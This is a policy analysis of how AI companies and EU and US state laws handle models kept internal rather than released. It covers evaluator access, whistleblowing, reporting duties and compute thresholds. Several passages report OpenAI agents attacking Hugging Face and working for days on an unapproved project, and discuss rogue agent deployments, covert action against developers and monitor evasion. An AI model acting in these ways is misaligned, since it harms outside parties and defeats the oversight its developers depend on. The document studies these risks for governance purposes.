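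A few months before the attack, METR examined whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become more robust within months. The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't quite fit the definition because OpenAI itself started them, but they worked together for days on a project that nobody at the company had approved.

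### What Meta and OpenAI promise about internal use

Meta has one of the few explicit rules on internal use. In version 2 of its framework, it promises to regularly assess catastrophic risk from using its models internally, and to give "relevant authorities" a summary "as appropriate" in an internal-use risk report. It will send faster updates if it sees dangerous capabilities increasing at an unprecedented rate. The promise fits Meta's view that keeping a model in-house does not make loss of control much less likely.

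Meta doesn't name the authorities, set a schedule or promise to publish anything, and "as appropriate" lets it decide when a summary is due. No internal-use risk report from Meta has turned up, though it may have sent one privately. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* runs to more than 100 pages, but its table of contents lists no section on internal use.

Meta's framework covers only models that Meta is "developing for deployment". That probably includes models meant for everyday use by staff, since Meta counts internal use as deployment. But it might not include a prototype that researchers only train and test, like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Meta could close this gap by applying the framework to every sufficiently capable model from the start of training.

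Meta is also developing a protocol for employees to report violations of the framework, anonymously if they choose, and promises to protect them from retaliation. All reports will go to its internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer, and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The last two also approve models, so an employee who objects to one of their decisions would be complaining partly to them. A direct route to the independent directors would be better.

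Since the attack, OpenAI has widened its monitoring and clarified which teams must respond to an alert and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It is also building software that can halt tests across the company, and setting thresholds for misaligned behaviour during training. Depending on which threshold a model reaches, OpenAI will contain it immediately, correct it during the run or correct it before the next one. These rules depend on what a model does, so the prototype could have triggered them in May, even though nobody planned to release it.

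OpenAI's rules are more detailed about stopping a model, while Meta promises more reporting to authorities about internal-only models. Neither company lets an outsider decide whether internal use may continue.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Later that month, Google, Meta and others joined them in signing a voluntary White House document in which they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported.

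Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, with access comparable to an employee's. Faculty can watch training, talk to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. But Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

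By mid-October Anthropic had also given employee-level access to a six-person team from METR. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the access but doubted that six people could audit the company, because he expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. METR is also investigating the breaches in Anthropic's tests.

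On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They will have access to whatever each assessment needs, such as unreleased versions of models, source code and monitoring systems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praises the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. The access is narrower than what Anthropic has committed to, though OpenAI has set clearer questions for the evaluators to answer.

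Apollo's assignment is the most relevant to internal-only models. Its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training did not reward models for covertly working against the company, that demanding tests don't provoke them to do so, that they have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

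Evaluators had to negotiate for terms like these. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October because they feared evaluators would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic says that evaluators it has already worked with now control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms, presumably including Faculty, the evaluator with the closest commercial ties to Anthropic. OpenAI says it doesn't seek to approve whole reports and will let evaluators disclose major redactions.

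Employees' freedom to speak matters as much as the contracts. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is right, evaluators who rely on interviews will learn less from staff who are afraid to speak, as Balesni says his former colleagues now are.

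### Does a withheld model get more scrutiny than a released one?

| | Open-weight model | Closed release | Internal-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests it | The developer and invited outsiders, then anyone with enough computing power | The developer and invited outsiders, then anyone through the service | The developer and anyone it invites |
| Who reads the results | The public, if the developer publishes a report | The public, if the developer publishes a report | The company and its evaluators, sometimes authorities; the public sees only what they disclose |
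| Who can object | Anyone, though nobody can recall the weights | Anyone, while the developer can still withdraw the model | Staff and evaluators, if they know about a problem |

Apart from anything the law requires, a model barred from release usually gets less scrutiny than a released one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that public criticism often leads companies to improve a released model, and that internal use brings no such pressure. Customers also test a released model in ways its developer did not plan. This matters because, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the settings in which researchers test a model. OpenAI found the faults in its long-running model only when staff began to use it.

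If Meta had kept the first Muse Spark in-house, it could have used the model for coding without telling anyone how it scored on a test of harmful behaviour by agents. For models that have reached certain levels of ability, Meta gives 50% or less as an example of an acceptable score on this test. The first Muse Spark scored 47.7%, and Meta reported that version 1.1 scored 1.1%. Outsiders can compare these scores because Meta released both models.

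A few withheld models have had deeper scrutiny than almost any released one. After the July attack, OpenAI gave Wijk and his colleagues about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, which is more than any ordinary customer sees. But OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the attack on its own network and its planned repairs. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators said they lost nothing important to their conclusions except what the report noted.

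METR has disclosed how such arrangements limit an evaluator. In its review of four companies, each company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor especially relevant, and it acknowledged that it needs good relationships with the companies. A company that expects embarrassing findings can decline to take part in the next review, but it can't stop customers from testing a product on sale.

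A developer can reasonably spend less effort checking an internal-only model's refusals, because few people can misuse it. That doesn't justify less scrutiny of what the model does on its own, since Hugging Face was exposed to OpenAI's prototype without being a customer or knowing it existed.

Outsiders also have few ways to object to a withheld model. Evaluators can publish criticism, subject to redactions, but they can't stop the company from using the model. The Decoder reported that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with the ability to run the models and analyse their training data. That would help outsiders understand an attack after it happened, but to object beforehand they would need to know that a company was about to give a capable new model access to its systems, and what tests of the model had found. Meta's promised internal-use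 reports could supply that information if Meta wrote them before such a deployment and sent them to someone with the authority to stop it.

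## Which legal duties begin with training and which with release?

A company has little reason to tell outsiders about a model it uses only internally unless the law requires it. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have laws on the most powerful AI models. None sets a level of danger at which a company must stop training a model or keep it in-house, and each company sets its own thresholds. A few legal duties begin with training, but many more begin when the model first reaches outsiders.

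### Europe asks for notice during training

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest model rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes this if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The Commission can also add a model below that threshold to the class, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

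The three American states set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. On a hypothetical cluster that performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second, a training run would pass the European threshold after about three days and the American one after about 29.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the condition is met or "it becomes known that it will be met" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that developers allocate computing power long before a large run, so they can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. Early notice matters most for models whose weights a developer plans to publish, because compliance is harder to secure after release.

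The developer has to show in the notice only that the model meets the condition. The Commission learns that a large model is coming, but not whether the model can help someone build a weapon, which the developer may not know yet.

A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it may find it harder to avoid the systemic-risk duties by shrinking the model. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that when a developer distils a model from a larger one, the computing used for the larger model counts towards the smaller model's total. That passage concerns the lower test for being a general-purpose model. If the Commission counts the same way for systemic risk, the computing Meta used for Muse Spark would count towards Muse Glimmer's total, although Meta treated Glimmer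 as too weak to fall under Meta's own framework.

### What Europe leaves until a model is on the market

Once a model with systemic risk is on the market, the EU AI Act requires its provider to evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The Act also mentions risks that stem from development, so a company planning to release a model can't leave all this work until the day of release. But the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* make these duties hard to apply to a model that never leaves the company. A "provider" is someone who develops a model and places it on the market, and the term "general-purpose AI model" excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

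The duty to notify also falls on a "provider". A company that plans to sell Larch, the imaginary hacking model, should therefore notify the Commission during training, while one that plans never to sell it can argue that it isn't a provider. A company with a model between the two thresholds usually hasn't decided whether to sell it. The safer reading is that it should notify, since the Commission's early warning would be of little use if a developer could avoid notifying by leaving its plans open.

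Whether the Act covers ordinary internal use is also uncertain. Recital 97 would leave out models that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't create a duty by itself, so a company could still rely on the narrower definitions.

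The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as being on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for third parties. If Larch checked every European customer's payment for fraud, it would be covered even though no customer could send it a request. It would probably not be covered if programmers in California used it to write the company's software. The same use in Dublin is a harder case, because a company that puts an AI system into service for its own use in the EU may count as having placed the underlying model on the market.

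### The Code of Practice and Meta's refusal

The Commission approved a voluntary Code of Practice in 2025 to help developers meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign must have a safety framework in place no later than four weeks after they notify the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. They must give the Commission's AI Office access to the framework within five working days of adopting it. They also promise to run lighter tests at set points during training.

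The model report is due later, by the time the model goes on the market, although a company acting in good faith may take up to 15 more working days if it first sends an interim version. Suppose Larch's developer notifies the Commission on 15 March, while planning the training run, and launches on 1 October. Its framework is due by 12 April and its report by 1 October, or about three weeks later with an interim report. If the developer decides in September to keep Larch in-house, it does not have to submit the report.

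The Code comes closer than the Act to requiring a development threshold. Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They set their own criteria for "acceptable", but they have to apply them before further development as well as before release.

Meta refused to sign the Code, TechCentral.ie reported, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, suggested that the EU's approach to regulation was flawed. The Act still applies to Meta. According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Meta can therefore write its own rules, but it has to persuade the Commission that they are adequate, and it can't rely on the Code's extra 15 days.

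The Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from some of the documentation that others owe to regulators and to companies building on the model, partly because publishing a model already reveals much of what the documents would contain. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. That limit is sensible, because publishing the weights tells people how a model is built but does not make it less dangerous. If training Muse Spark Open took more than 10^25 operations, as seems very likely for a model of its size, its licence makes no difference to these duties.

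Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through an interface or its source code, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Recall works only for a closed release, so the Commission would need to act before an open model is released. Unless the model is already on sale, the Commission may then have little more to go on than the developer's notice.

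### California regulates the developer, then the launch

California's earliest duties apply to companies rather than models. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, or has begun a training run intended to use that much. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large" frontier developer and has much more extensive duties.

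In California, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework even if it never releases a model. The framework must describe how the company sets and tests its danger thresholds, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so the law allows but does not require separate tiers for development and release. It must also explain how the company protects unreleased weights, manages the risks of internal use (including a model evading oversight), and reviews its safeguards before deploying a model or using it "extensively internally". Extensive internal use is therefore a separate decision point under the law, as it now is at OpenAI.

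The law then obliges the company to comply with what it wrote. This gives legal force to Meta's promise to continue developing a critical model only with validated safeguards, and to OpenAI's rule on halting work at Critical. OpenAI's choice to pause Astra job by job in August therefore raised a legal question as well as a policy one, although OpenAI could have argued that it hadn't yet rated the model Critical. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

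A company can avoid its own threshold by rewriting it, but it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Meta dated version 2 of its framework 7 April 2026, so if removing "Stop development" was a material change, the justification was due by 7 May. The change log contains no justification, but Meta may consider its announcement of the new version enough or may have published its reasons elsewhere.

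Other duties begin with deployment, which SB 53 defines as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly for help with developing or evaluating it doesn't count. Neither does use by staff, although Meta's definition of deployment includes it. At or before deployment, the developer must publish a transparency report, which can be a model card, and a large developer must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

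The words "modification" and "copying" clearly cover open weights, but the law has no extra rule for them. It requires a report when a company deploys a "new" model or a "substantially modified" one. A company that had sold Larch for a year and then published the identical weights could argue that it was deploying neither, and so owed no new report, even though it couldn't reverse the release. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, which makes it easier to call the model substantially modified. If it was, Meta had to summarise its risk assessment by the day of release. The model card may have included that summary, even though the full evaluation report was still to come.

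### What California learns about internal use

A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. This makes mandatory something close to the internal-use reports that Meta promises in its framework.

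The public will not see these summaries. The legislature removed the assessments from public disclosure while amending the bill, made the summaries confidential and exempted them from the state's public records law. The emergency office must also limit access to staff who specifically need the information, so a few of its officials are the only outsiders certain to be told.

California also protects whistleblowers if they are employees, not contractors, whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power over the problem if they reasonably believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public or has broken the law. The law does not list independent evaluators among the people they may tell, so the two researchers who believe OpenAI fired them over their contact with evaluators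 would need to rely on some other protection.

Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports it receives with officers and directors at least quarterly. They don't have to share a report with anyone accused in it. Meta's directors would therefore hear about complaints, which the company's own planned protocol doesn't provide for.

### New York and Illinois

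New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of California's structure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 but had already agreed with legislators to change it because she considered it too vague, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That version would have set a legal release threshold by forbidding a large developer to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act has no equivalent.

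New York added a registration requirement. Under the text from the New York State Senate (2026), a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without first filing a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services and paying a share of the office's costs. The duty covers models still in development, but it is weaker than a licence to train because the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the office isn't supposed to judge the model. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which would hardly affect a company with revenue above $500 million.

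New York is stricter in smaller ways. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The office must approve any alternative to quarterly summaries of internal-use assessments, and it may share the summaries with other government bodies, including the attorney general. Violations after the first can cost $3 million each. The act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a company could avoid it by keeping a withheld model out of the state.

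Illinois' law is the first in America to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires registration from January 2027, and a published framework and a yearly audit from January 2028. The auditor may see unredacted documents, and the auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

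This is the most useful of the state rules for internal-only models because the audit doesn't depend on a release. An auditor could check whether the company followed its own framework while using Larch in-house and whether it sent the required summaries. But the audit only checks compliance, so if the framework lets a company use a dangerous model with weak monitoring, an auditor could still find that the company had followed it.

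### The bill that began before training

In 2024, California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September. According to an early analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, along with certain models fine-tuned from them.

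The April version, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), asked the developer to determine before training whether a model qualified for a "limited duty exemption", which meant reasonably ruling out hazardous capabilities. The final bill would instead have required the developer, before training, to have protections against theft, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down fully.

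The final bill also set a threshold for internal use. If there was an unreasonable risk that a model would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties, its developer could train and evaluate it but could not use it for anything else or offer it to the public. Under this rule, Larch's developer could have studied the model even if the risk was unreasonable, but could not have let its programmers use it for everyday work. None of the laws now in force separates training and evaluation from other internal use in this way.

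The bill would have applied the same test to publishing weights as to selling access. Its shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, an accommodation to open-weight developers, who couldn't have shut down other people's copies. For published weights, the bill therefore relied on developers to apply the test correctly before release.

Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered models based on their cost and size, not on whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that smaller specialised models might be just as harmful. His objection has some force against any computing threshold, including the one in SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later. It is weaker against controls on internal use, because a company's most capable models are the most likely to run its research and have access to its servers. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that SB 53 leaves out many of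 SB 1047's stricter requirements, including those that applied before training.

### An export rule that favoured publication

For a few months in 2025, American law on paper treated unpublished weights more strictly than published ones. The Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published on 15 January, mainly restricted exports of advanced chips. It also required a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training had taken more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies based in close allies.

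Published weights were exempt because American export controls generally don't cover information that anyone can obtain. Closed models less powerful than the best open one were also exempt. Larch's developer would have needed a licence to copy the private weights to its own data centre in a country outside the favoured group, but not to post them online, where a hostile government could download them.

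The officials judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks at the time, when the best closed models were ahead, and they saw no point in guarding a file that anybody could copy. The rule also protected weights that companies had chosen to keep private, so it was a security measure rather than a judgment on publication. But the government considered a foreign rival's access to such a model dangerous enough to require a licence, while leaving developers free to publish the weights, which was the quickest way to give that access.

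A company probably would not have published its best model just to avoid the paperwork, since it would have given up the income from selling access. The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The withdrawal ended the odd favorable treatment of published models and also removed a legal reason to guard unpublished weights.

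### One model under each set of rules

Suppose a developer used more than 10^26 operations to train a model called Larch. The developer had revenue above $500 million, works partly in New York and Illinois, and plans to sell in Europe. It first keeps Larch in-house, then sells access to it, and then publishes the weights.

| Law | Kept in-house | Closed product | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice within two weeks of knowing that training will pass 10^25 operations; other duties uncertain | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security and documentation | The same; no open-source exemption |
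| EU Code of Practice (signatories) | Framework within four weeks of notice; light tests during training | Model report by launch, or up to 15 working days later with an interim report | Updated report if the change undermines the earlier risk assessment |
| California, SB 53 | Published framework; confidential summaries on internal use; incident reports within 15 days | Transparency report by launch | New report only if the model is new or substantially modified |
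| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California, plus registration; incident reports within 72 hours | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Registration from 2027; framework and yearly audit from 2028; summaries on internal use; incident reports within 72 hours | As in California | As in California |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Security, shutdown and safety protocol before training; no use beyond training and testing if the risk is unreasonable | No release if the risk is unreasonable | The same, with shutdown limited to the developer's copies |
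| US export rule (withdrawn) | Licence to send the weights to most countries | The same | None |

### Where a withheld model escapes

A company whose model stays in the first column is registered, has a published framework and, from 2028, is audited. Nobody outside the company has a right to the model's test results. State officials receive a summary only if the company has made an assessment, and they can't order the company to stop using the model because the summary worries them. The summary may also arrive too late. On a quarterly schedule, a model could work on the company's research for almost three months before officials received the first summary. If a new model appears every four months, that is most of the time between models.

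The state laws don't define "internal use" either. OpenAI treated the exercise in which its agents attacked Hugging Face as testing, and a company could omit such exercises from its summaries by arguing that evaluating a model isn't using it. The prototype involved was never meant for release, so no transparency report would have described it.

An attack like that one would not clearly count as a critical safety incident either. The definition in all three states covers catastrophic harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage) and loss of control that kills or injures someone. The only other part that could apply covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI found little evidence that its agents were trying to fool people,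 so it could have concluded in good faith that it had nothing to report.

The same gap applies to theft, because unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy copied Larch's weights and kept them, the company would not have to report the theft to any of the three states as a critical incident. Companies that sign the European code promise to report a theft of weights within five days, but Meta has made no such promise under the code.

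The state laws are stricter than the companies on one point. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes information a model gives out if people can find it in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't claim the exception by showing that Kimi K3 would give the same answer. The definition also covers risk from developing and storing a model, so in principle it applies even to a model that nobody outside the company will ever use.

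New York could close some of these gaps without a new law. Its office may adopt rules requiring further reports that would serve safety and transparency, and the act gives plans that follow a serious incident as one example. The office could use that power to define internal use, ask for a summary before a company gives a new model access to its systems, and require notice when somebody steals the weights.
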